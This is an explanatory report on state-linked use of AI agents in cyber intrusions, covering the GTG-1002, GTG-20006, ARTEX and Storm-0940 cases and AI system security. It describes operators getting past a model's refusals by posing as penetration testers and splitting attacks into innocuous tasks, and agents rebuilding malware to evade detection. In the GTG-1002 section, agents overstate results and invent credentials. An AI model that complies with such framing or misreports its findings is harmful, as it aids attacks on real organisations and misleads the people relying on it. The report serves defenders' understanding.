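# State use of AI in cyber attacks and its effect on the security of AI systems

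## State cyber operations and what it means to secure an AI system

A state cyber operation is an action that a government, or a group working for it, takes against other people's computers without their consent. Governments have run such operations for decades, mostly with skilled people typing commands. Since at least 2023, some have also used language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. More recently they have used AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and carry them out with software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. AI systems are also worth attacking, so their owners have to protect them against intruders who have a state's money and patience. This threat has led to a dispute about shutdown. Being able to switch off an AI system easily is a basic safeguard if the system misbehaves, but some argue that it is a liability because an enemy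 could switch the system off.

### What states want from a network, and who does the work

In espionage, the intruder copies information and leaves the victim's systems running, because a broken system draws attention and yields no more information. In sabotage, the intruder disrupts or destroys a system. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, set back Iran's nuclear programme in this way. In pre-positioning, the intruder gains access, does very little with it, and keeps it for a later conflict.

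Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, is a well-documented case of pre-positioning. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and their domestic and foreign partners, describes how the group got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases keeping access for at least five years. The intruders returned to the same victims over years to collect fresh passwords, and otherwise did almost nothing. Many of these targets had little espionage value, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), from the US transport security agency TSA, describes a strategic shift in Chinese activity from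 espionage towards this kind of preparation. Espionage has continued, however. A later US intelligence assessment, reported by the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, listed a compromise of American telecommunications networks alongside the Volt Typhoon campaign.

States also steal money. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and that the proceeds help pay for its strategic weapons (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

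The people who carry out state cyber operations may have close or loose ties to the government. A state agency, such as a military intelligence unit, is part of the government and acts on its orders. A contractor is a private company or freelancer that an agency pays for access, tools or stolen data. A state-aligned group shares the government's aims and may receive its protection or help, but outsiders cannot show that it takes orders. Public reports often blur these categories. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) links the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard to GRU Unit 26165, part of Russian military intelligence, but describes two Chinese groups only as "state-affiliated", which could mean an agency, a contractor or something looser. The difference matters when a government wants to hold another government responsible, but less to a defender, who faces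 much the same intrusion either way.

### The seven stages of an attack

Most descriptions of intrusions, including those that involve AI, use a model devised by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Their paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the military term "kill chain" and divided an intrusion into seven stages. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that includes all seven stages, in which a government wants to disrupt an election in another country.

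1. Reconnaissance is the selection and study of a target. The attacker identifies the electoral commission and learns which of its computers face the internet.
2. Weaponisation is the preparation of an attack that fits the target. The attacker finds a flaw in software that the commission runs and builds something to exploit it.
3. Delivery gets the attack to the target, for instance in a deceptive email to a member of staff.
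4. Exploitation is the moment at which the attacker's code runs, or the attacker otherwise gets past the barrier. From this foothold the attacker reads mail and files and works out where the important data sits.
5. Installation secures lasting access. The attacker places a hidden program on the server that stores the voter registration records.
6. Command and control is the channel through which the hidden program receives orders from outside.
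7. Actions on objectives are whatever the attacker came to do. The commission prints its rolls a week before the vote, as the attacker knows from stolen documents, so the attacker wipes the server and its backups eight days before.

The early stages look much the same whatever the purpose. An attacker who copied the commission's documents and left would have committed espionage, while one who waited at the sixth stage for a political crisis would have been pre-positioning. A defender who finds the hidden program therefore has to infer the intruder's intention from their target and habits, as the American agencies did with Volt Typhoon.

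Hutchins and his colleagues concluded from the chain that a defender needs to block only one stage, because the attacker has to succeed at all seven. This holds even against a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has released a fix. An attacker with a new flaw usually reuses old tools and servers at other stages, where the defender can recognise them. Attackers reuse them to save effort, which in 2011 was human effort. Hutchins and his colleagues wrote of "manually operated" intrusions with "hands on the keyboard". An AI agent that could build new tools for each victim with little effort would weaken the argument, though the attacker would still have to get through every stage.

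In Dubber and Lazar's version of the election attack, no human operates the system after the first instruction. They call such a system a military AI cyber agent (MAICA), a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations for a state. Writing in 2025, they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed one. They argued that specialised AI tools could already do the first six stages with little or no human help, but were weakest at the last, which requires judgement about a messy network and a political aim. Their evidence for the individual stages is uneven, mixing use by real state groups with laboratory prototypes. Tools that work separately are also some way from a single system that can carry out the whole attack.

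### AI models as things to use and things to protect

A language model consists mainly of its model weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through accounts, which gives them some control over misuse. They can watch for suspicious use, close accounts, and build in refusal safeguards, which are training and filters that make the model decline harmful requests. An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can run it outside the developer's supervision. If a state group runs such a model on its own machines, the developer has no account to close, and the group can retrain the model to remove the refusals.

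AI agents add the ability to act. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) reported that agents had gone within a year from small tasks in limited demonstrations to multi-step tasks over longer periods, though still unreliably and largely in controlled settings. Agents have improved considerably since then. An agent also needs access to passwords and files and permission to run commands, so an attacker who takes control of it gets those too.

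Security specialists sort the harm that an intruder can do under three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three apply to AI systems.

Confidentiality means only authorised people can read or copy something. For an AI developer, the most serious loss of confidentiality is the theft of model weights. A thief with enough computing power could run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer could not take the copy back. Records of what users typed are also confidential, and may interest a foreign intelligence service more than the weights.

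Integrity means that a system and its data remain as their owner intended. An attacker who tampers with training data, edits the weights or changes an agent's tools can subvert the model's behaviour while it appears to work normally. An attacker can also do this without breaking in, through prompt injection, by placing text in something the AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system treats it as an instruction.

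A system is available if it works when its rightful users need it. An attacker can deny availability by flooding a service with traffic, erasing the machines that run it, or cutting their power or cooling. In the Volt Typhoon advisory, CISA, NSA and FBI warned that the group's access could allow it to manipulate the air conditioning in server rooms or disrupt energy and water controls. The warning was not about AI, but AI data centres also depend on power, cooling and water.

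The argument about easily disabled AI systems concerns availability. A shutdown control is any technical or legal means of stopping an AI system, from revoking credentials to cutting power. An attacker who gains access to it can use it to force an outage. Hardening means changing a system to make it more difficult to break into, steal, subvert or stop, and it creates a tension that is less acute for ordinary software. An owner who suspects that someone is stealing the weights or steering the model may want to stop everything at once, giving up availability to protect confidentiality and integrity. A hospital or an army that relied on the system might prefer to keep it running. This tension arises from measures that make the system harder to stop, since the owner may one day need to stop it too, and rarely from measures against theft.

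### How investigators name an attacker, and who publishes

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an attack, stated with a degree of confidence. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a practitioner's guide, follows the political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan in separating three levels. Technical traces explain the incident, comparison with other incidents identifies the campaign and the group running it, and a political judgement settles who is responsible. The guide's six kinds of evidence are the victim, the apparent intent, the working methods, the tools, traces of personal identity and the servers used. Governments can add other evidence, and Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, lists human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics alongside technical forensics. He also points out that attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden,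 which leaves some room for deterrence.

Outsiders can seldom check claims about who carried out an attack, because intelligence agencies protect their sources, companies protect their customers, and "high confidence" has no standard meaning across organisations. AI companies have the requests that a group typed into the model, a kind of evidence that older investigations lacked. In the first public cases, Microsoft recognised servers and other infrastructure that it already associated with known groups and passed the information to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its platform. This method works well for groups that investigators already track, but it could miss a new group or a known one using accounts not linked to it.

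Selective publication narrows the picture further. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) found that commercial security firms study only some threats and publish on only some of those, preferring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. Their reports largely leave out charities and activists, who cannot pay for expensive protection. The paper concludes that such reporting serves as advertising as much as intelligence.

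*The rise of responsible behavior*, by Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, describes Western security companies weighing their commercial interests against national security when they report on Western hacking groups. Published reports on these groups have declined. Governments do not fill the gap. According to ORF America (2023), a Washington research group, they treat public attribution as a political choice and often stay silent even about attacks by others. They seldom disclose their own operations, and public knowledge of American pre-positioning comes largely from the press. The New York Times, for example, reported in 2019 that US Cyber Command had planted potentially disruptive software in Russia's electricity grid.

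Most of the public record of state AI use comes from American companies describing how America's rivals use American models. This is reasonable evidence that those rivals use AI for hacking, but not that the United States and its allies do not. It also can show little of what any state does with models on its own computers.

### From automated hacking to language models, 2016–2024

Computers could find and exploit software flaws without human help before language models were useful for the task. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of a contest between machines in Las Vegas. More than 100 teams had entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final. Each team's computer had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair its own copy and prove the flaws against its opponents, all without help from its makers.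 Availability acted as a multiplier in the scoring, Tom Geller reported in Communications of the ACM, so a machine could not win by making its software secure but unusable. The winner, Mayhem, had trouble keeping its software available midway through but still finished with 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the programme, claimed "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed. However, the machines had competed on a purpose-built network that was simpler than a real one, and Mayhem came last of 15 when it then entered a contest against human teams.

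On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published the first detailed disclosures about states' use of language models. They reported on five groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group researched satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for defence experts and drafted material probably meant for deceptive emails, while the Iranian group asked for help with code to evade detection. One of the Chinese groups translated technical papers and corrected code, and the model refused its request for code with a potentially malicious purpose. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that the company's models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work, and Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the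 models it monitored. Both companies had an interest in that conclusion, but the activities they listed support it, because the groups were using a chatbot for research, translation and routine programming. By contrast, in November 2025 Anthropic, another American AI developer, disclosed an operation labelled GTG-1002 in which AI agents carried out much of the intrusion themselves.

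## How AI agents carry out intrusions for states

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its language model Claude write and run software. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, is the main source on the case. The company attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's term for people it observes abusing AI). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke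 into a handful of them.

The group had written an offensive framework, which is software that connects AI agents to hacking tools so they can run an intrusion. The framework used Claude as a coordinator to break a large attack into small technical jobs, give them to separate Claude agents, and carry the results from one session to the next. Most of the hacking tools were free programs that security professionals use routinely, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude.

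Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got around the refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was taking part in a defensive test. The story was plausible because companies do hire outsiders to break into their networks and find weaknesses, a service known as penetration testing, and the technical steps are much the same as in a real attack. The framework also helped the operators avoid refusals by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password works. The campaign went on for so long that the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

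A person started each intrusion by entering a target. Agents then studied the target's systems with very little guidance, often for several targets at once, and kept separate records for each. In one of the successful intrusions, they mapped the whole internal network and identified the most valuable databases. Next, the agents looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code and wrote a report. The framework then stopped while a person read the report and decided whether to go ahead. In Anthropic's worked example of this part of the attack, the agents spent one to four hours and the person spent two to ten minutes.

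Once they had approval, the agents broke in, collected passwords and other credentials, and worked out which systems each one would open. A person reviewed the credentials and authorised their use on particularly sensitive systems. The agents had the most freedom when handling data. Against one technology company, they searched the databases, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the results by intelligence value. In a worked example of this kind, the agents needed two to six hours, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes approving which data to take. The agents kept notes so that the work could resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

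Dubber and Lazar had judged AI tools to be weakest at the last stage of the kill chain, but the agents in GTG-1002 were most independent at that stage. The two findings are compatible because the last stage in GTG-1002 was sorting a stolen database, which is much easier than deciding when to wipe a country's voter rolls. An espionage campaign therefore provides little evidence of how agents would manage sabotage.

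Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company based this on the tempo and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, so the estimate mainly measures how much of the activity came from the agents. A decision to break into a government agency takes a few minutes, so it adds very little to the human share. "Tactical" work also excludes the choice of targets and presumably the effort of building the framework. People still approved the move from reconnaissance to a real break-in, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what data to take and keep. In a shorter account on its website, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

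That shorter account at first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is at least hundreds of times slower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands. Anthropic took the speed as proof that the model was working autonomously, but ordinary scripts can run that fast too. The requests themselves and what the agents did with the answers, both of which Anthropic could see, are better evidence.

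Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every claimed result, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not explain why most of the 30 targets had no confirmed intrusion, so it is unclear whether the agents' mistakes or the targets' defences were the reason.

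The attribution is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic stated it with high confidence but published no evidence for it. The full report names no victims and contains no technical indicators, which are traces such as server addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic also did not describe a link to a known group's servers, of the kind Microsoft found in 2024. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for the Chinese state's role, and Anthropic sells the model and used the same report to recommend AI for cyber defence. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* notes that China's government regularly denies conducting or condoning the theft of data by hacking. Anthropic's account of what the agents did is more credible than its attribution, because it had direct access to the agents' activity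 but had to infer who directed them.

### The Russia-linked group that rebuilt its malware

Ten months later, Anthropic published a case that outsiders could check more easily. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group it describes, GTG-20006, spied on or prepared to spy on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, military and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies.

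At least one of the operators spoke Russian, and Anthropic found the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Western intelligence agencies have attributed that group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Unlike in the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic published technical indicators. Microsoft's reporting also supports Anthropic's account. Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026. In August it added that AI had helped with a significant portion of the group's operations, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*. Neither company published evidence that the Russian government ordered the work, but the link to a known group makes the attribution much stronger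 than the one for GTG-1002.

The group had its own malicious software for Windows computers and phones, a platform for imitating government organisations in deceptive emails, and a console for managing hijacked accounts. Agents kept these systems running. They collected information about targets from public sources, registered internet domains, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Inside victims' networks, they ran commands, gathered passwords and moved between machines under the operators' direction. They then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

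The group directed much of its effort at Ukraine's drone industry. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days taking it apart to learn the product's design, parts and suppliers. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests with ties to Ukraine. Some targets had no obvious connection to the war. For instance, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

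How the group maintained its malware matters most for defenders. Security products recognise many malicious programs by their signatures, which are patterns characteristic of a known file. In the past, attackers would use a custom tool until a security company discovered it and distributed a signature. They then had to write a new version, which took time and skilled labour. GTG-20006 used agents to do this work. Some agents checked whether security products had begun to flag the group's tools. If a product had, agents modified, rebuilt and rechecked the program until nothing flagged it. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use.

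A made-up example shows why this shortens the useful life of a defence. Suppose defenders need ten days to find a new tool and distribute a signature, and the attackers then need twenty days to build a replacement. The attackers have a working tool for ten days out of every thirty. If agents cut the rebuilding time to one day, each signature holds the attackers up for only that day, and they have a working tool for ten days out of every eleven. To return to the original proportion, the defenders would have to find and block each new version within half a day.

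This loop has limits. The agents can respond only to detections they can observe, so a defender who spots the malware without revealing it gives them nothing to react to. A rebuilt program also has to do the same things as the old one, and copying a whole mailbox or adding a new device to someone's account looks suspicious even if the file has changed. Hutchins and his colleagues counted on attackers to reuse their tools. Easy rebuilding undermines that assumption for defenses that rely on file signatures, but much less for those that watch what an intruder does. The group seems not to have relied on rebuilding alone, since it designed some of its malware to stop victims' computers from receiving security updates.

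Anthropic wrote that capable attackers can now outpace traditional detection "at least in theory", but it gave no figures for how often the agents rebuilt a tool or how long this took. It also did not report any invented credentials or other failures by the agents. The models may have become more reliable since GTG-1002, or the company may have focused on what worked. Still, the operators had to keep refining the agents' instructions, so the system did not run perfectly by itself. Because the group depended on Claude, Anthropic could interrupt the work by closing accounts, but it could not stop the group from connecting similar workflows to another company's model.

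### ARTEX

Both groups had to build their own frameworks, but in July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 published one, ARTEX, that anyone could download. The developer said that the penetration-testing tool was for authorised tests only. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language, as Shivam describes in *ARTEX explained* (2026). It divides the objective into tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which use existing security tools and choose their next steps based on what they find. The operator can follow the work on a dashboard and intervene.

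ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to outside models, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Chinese models such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the copies that attackers controlled, according to an FBI notice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The FBI said this was because they were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable safeguards against requests framed as penetration testing. The people behind GTG-1002 had to invent a security firm to get past Claude's refusals, but an attacker who pairs ARTEX with a permissive model hardly needs a cover story, because the software is made for penetration testing.

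In the notice, issued on 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, arms companies, hospitals and many other kinds of organisation. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers over a system, less than three hours after first targeting the victim. The FBI also cited more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles that researchers had found exposed on the internet, and the total was probably much higher, as Phillips reported in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (2026).

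The figure of under three hours describes the fastest cases, not the average, as IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports. It came from Microsoft's data, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* (2026), so the FBI's use of it does not independently confirm Microsoft's finding. The number of consoles matches a count by the security company Check Point, which identified 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of them publicly accessible. This is not a count of attacks, and some of the consoles may belong to legitimate testers, though Check Point did find several criminal users. Its researchers also got into the databases of ten badly configured copies, which suggests that some attackers protect their own agents poorly.

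The FBI's notice named no government, and many of the attacks on record were ordinary crime. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike thought the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China who wanted money. It had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, because the prompts were in Chinese and the tool came from China. The tool's origin is weak evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX, and finding traces of it in a network reveals very little about who the attacker was. Police in South Korea also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

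The developer withdrew the original tool on 8 October and later announced that there would be no more public versions. By then other people had made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO was also circulating, so the withdrawal probably did little to stop misuse.

### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

Microsoft reported the best-documented case of a state-linked group using ARTEX. On 21 October 2026 it said that Storm-0940, a group active since 2021, had used the tool against hundreds of organisations since as early as September. Microsoft called the group "China-state aligned", which leaves its exact tie to the government unclear. It also blamed the group for a break-in at ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their clients' systems. ConnectWise accepted this, partly based on information from Microsoft, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft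 ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026).

In one part of the campaign, between 10 and 14 October, the group's servers made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, and every attempt failed. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that almost 98 percent of the attempts ran into a lockout. Locking an account after repeated wrong guesses is a long-established defence, and it still worked against an AI-driven tool.

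The group had more success with stolen credentials for ConnectWise's own cloud applications. Nobody has explained publicly how it got them. ConnectWise's customers had already given these applications access to their Microsoft 365 systems, so the agents could sign in as one of them without any employee's password. The agents tried this on more than 2,250 customers. In some of the systems they entered, they looked around, changed credentials so they could return, and altered administrators' powers.

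Published accounts disagree about the scale. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the attackers gained access to all 2,250 customers, but Microsoft wrote only that they tried to sign in. The security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers by 16 October and counted more than 300 a day later. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the intruder read or took any data. It found that most of the targeting across the whole campaign had failed, but the group had gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations.

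It is also unclear how fast the attack on ConnectWise's customers was and how much of its speed depended on AI. Microsoft reported 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute for the attack, but gave the same figure for the peak of the failed password guessing. The stolen credentials produced a slower burst of just over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins went through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list". Such a script does not require a language model. Microsoft credited ARTEX with speeding up the scanning, the password guessing and the misuse of the applications, but a simple script might have done some of this work.

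Less is known about the people behind Storm-0940 than about those in Anthropic's two cases. Anthropic had a record of the operators' instructions from its own accounts, but Microsoft had no comparable record. Microsoft described ARTEX as needing little human interaction, which indicates what the tool can do rather than how the operators used it. Somebody chose the targets and obtained the ConnectWise credentials or recognised their value, and it is not publicly known whether agents helped with either task.

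ConnectWise switched off its backup service and two other cloud services as a precaution. On 25 October it was still testing the backup service before restoring customers' access, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Storm-0940 mainly steals data, and there is no sign that it wanted an outage, but customers lost the backup service for days because ConnectWise could not trust it while the intruder might still be inside.

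CrowdStrike says a second Chinese espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, also uses ARTEX. iAfrica reports that, by CrowdStrike's count, the group had more than 200 targets in 14 countries and compromised at least nine of those targets.

### The reported breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX to breach computer systems at several US government agencies. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes hacking and accused others of spreading disinformation for political purposes, while the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. President Trump played the matter down, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

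Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* lists suspected intrusions that the New York Times linked to ARTEX, involving the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Department of Agriculture. A CIA breach that had come to light earlier affected an unclassified system for analysing publicly available intelligence. A US official told the Associated Press that it had exposed no classified information. Reports of the New York Times article differ on whether ARTEX was also involved in the CIA breach. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive from any of the agencies.

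Officials and specialists found so many intrusions at once unusual and thought that AI was making entry easier, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. Tools like ARTEX use a familiar method, repeatedly trying to exploit known flaws that a target's owner has not yet fixed. It was unclear whether the intrusions were a deliberate Chinese operation against these agencies or opportunistic probing like that seen in earlier campaigns, but either could succeed against an agency that is slow to install fixes.

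Earlier the same week, CISA had issued an alert that attackers were increasingly using "agentic offensive frameworks" such as ARTEX, which it found made intrusions faster and larger in scale. The US government has not publicly confirmed a Chinese AI attack on its own agencies. The FBI's notice did not connect ARTEX to the agency breaches or blame China for them. CISA's reported findings concern a type of tool. Microsoft's findings concern Storm-0940 and do not show that this group entered the agencies' systems.

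The claim that China used ARTEX against US agencies rests on what officials told one newspaper. The officials may well have good evidence that they cannot publish. The other reports on ARTEX support the claim only by showing that at least one China-aligned group uses the tool and that the tool works against organisations with weak defences.

### What the operators do and what the agents do

In both of Anthropic's cases, people directed the operation and agents did most of the work between human decisions. Other investigators have found a similar division of work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an operator who sent instructions over the messaging service Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek. The agent could list targets, find suitable tools and start attacks without human intervention. But the attacks with a confirmed effect were the ones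 the operator carried out by hand.

Anthropic found something similar in a third group, GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators included two computer science undergraduates. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, and some agents kept working while the operators were away. The operators mostly developed the system and read its output, but became more involved once they had a way into a victim's network. The group collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic did not show that the group worked for the state.

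An attack on Taiwan may have come closest to running without people. The country's digital ministry confirmed the "near-autonomous" attack in July 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), a blog post from a security software vendor. In about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. If that description is accurate, agents can already sustain an intrusion for days with very little help, at least where weak sign-in systems let them in.

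Most of the techniques in these cases were old. The agents scanned networks, sent deceptive emails, tried stolen passwords and exploited flaws that owners had not fixed. Microsoft described Storm-0940 as adding agents to "existing offensive security workflows". The main exception is GTG-10007, whose agents spent long periods searching security products and network equipment for previously unknown flaws (zero-days). One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its own test systems to confirm several new flaws in a security product. If state groups can do this routinely, defenders will face new flaws much more often, and installing the available fixes will protect them less.

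For now, the larger change is in how many targets a small group can attempt. Vapor Panda got into at least nine organisations out of more than 200, which may be a success rate of less than 5 percent. A rate that low would hardly justify a week of skilled work on every target, but it is worthwhile if agents make the attempts and people only review the promising results. Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002 allow a rough estimate of the human time involved. If each of the 30 targets had needed six decisions of twenty minutes, the longest approval time in the two worked examples, the total would have been 60 hours. Four decisions of two minutes each would have taken four hours in total. A small team could manage even 60 hours in a couple of weeks, though neither estimate includes building the framework or checking for invented results.

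By the same arithmetic, states seem to have little reason to remove people from these decisions. Doing so would save a few minutes per approval and the time agents spend waiting for someone to read their report, but the state would lose its check on fabricated findings and its control over which foreign systems its agents break into.

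## How much AI adds to a state's cyber operations

AI could strengthen a state's hackers by saving staff time, letting agents complete intrusions that used to need experts, and shortening the time between the release of a software fix and an attack on computers that lack it. A state can gain these advantages only if it can get a capable model and keep using it. Each gain needs its own evidence, because the cases on record show what groups did with AI but not what they would have achieved without it.

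### Routine work

State hackers mostly use language models as other people do. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), a regular report on misuse, lists research and troubleshooting as the most common uses. Some attackers asked for organization charts of the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which help them decide whom to deceive and whom to impersonate. One tried to identify the exact computer a particular person used by asking the model to find photographs of that person with it.

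Chinese groups have the widest range of recorded uses of AI. The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026) reports that Mustang Panda used Google's model Gemini to compile files on people in Pakistan and on separatist organisations in several countries. APT41 had Gemini explain the manuals of hacking tools and correct the group's attack code. The security company TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* adds two cases of programming. Earth Krahang used AI to turn a published exploit into a tool for scanning large numbers of systems, and Earth Naga used it to write a program that loads a back door.

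ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the Iranian group APT42 used models to research its targets, write emails that suited their biographies and get local expressions right. Groups with suspected links to Russia used a model to write harmless code, which they added as padding to malware for Ukrainian targets. Google counted 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting in one program, which were probably there only to make it look like ordinary administrative software.

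North Korea's best-known use of AI is job fraud. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, and they now use AI to help write applications and appear credible in interviews, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). Other North Koreans pose as corporate recruiters. One such group, UNC2970, used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at security and defence companies. In 2026 a suspected North Korean group created fake recruiters to approach people at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. The recruiters' photographs carried SynthID, a watermark that identifies AI-generated images. The group then led its targets to a fake meeting site and persuaded them to run a harmful script.

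This kind of deception seems well suited to language models, because fluent English and a plausible life story used to take effort and now take almost none. It is harder to say how much money it brings in. TrendAI reports that a group probably aligned with North Korea stole $285 million from the cryptocurrency platform Drift Protocol, but does not attribute the theft to AI. TrendAI describes North Korean and Russian use of commercial AI as generally limited and supporting.

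Most of these findings come from companies that study America's rivals. But CNews' *Гибридный заход* reports that F6, a Russian security company, found nine state-aligned groups using AI against Russian targets in 2026, after only isolated cases in 2025. The targets included industrial companies, retailers, government bodies and the military sector. Some of the evidence is thin. F6 concluded that AI had written one group's script from the format and structure of its comments. It inferred that another group, PhantomCore, used the offensive framework CyberStrikeAI from traces of the tool on one of the group's machines. PhantomCore has also encrypted victims' systems for profit since 2024. The ninth "group" is activity that F6 could not attribute to anyone.

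CNews does not name the governments behind the nine groups, so its count is weak evidence about the United States and its allies. Some of the groups could equally work for countries that are friendly to Russia but also spy on it. There is still too little public information about American and allied use of AI in hacking to compare it with China's or North Korea's. Google's May report mentions Saudi Arabia, an American partner, but for political messaging rather than hacking.

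Company records show what a group asked a model to do, but rarely whether the answer made an operation succeed. TrendAI's report calls AI "no longer an experimental capability" in one place but describes the Chinese groups as "still in an exploratory phase" in another. In February 2026 Google saw no "paradigm shift" in what state groups could do. By September its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that all attackers used AI in some capacity and had benefited, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Both views can be right, because attackers may all use AI and still save only a few hours a week each.

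### What agents can do in tests

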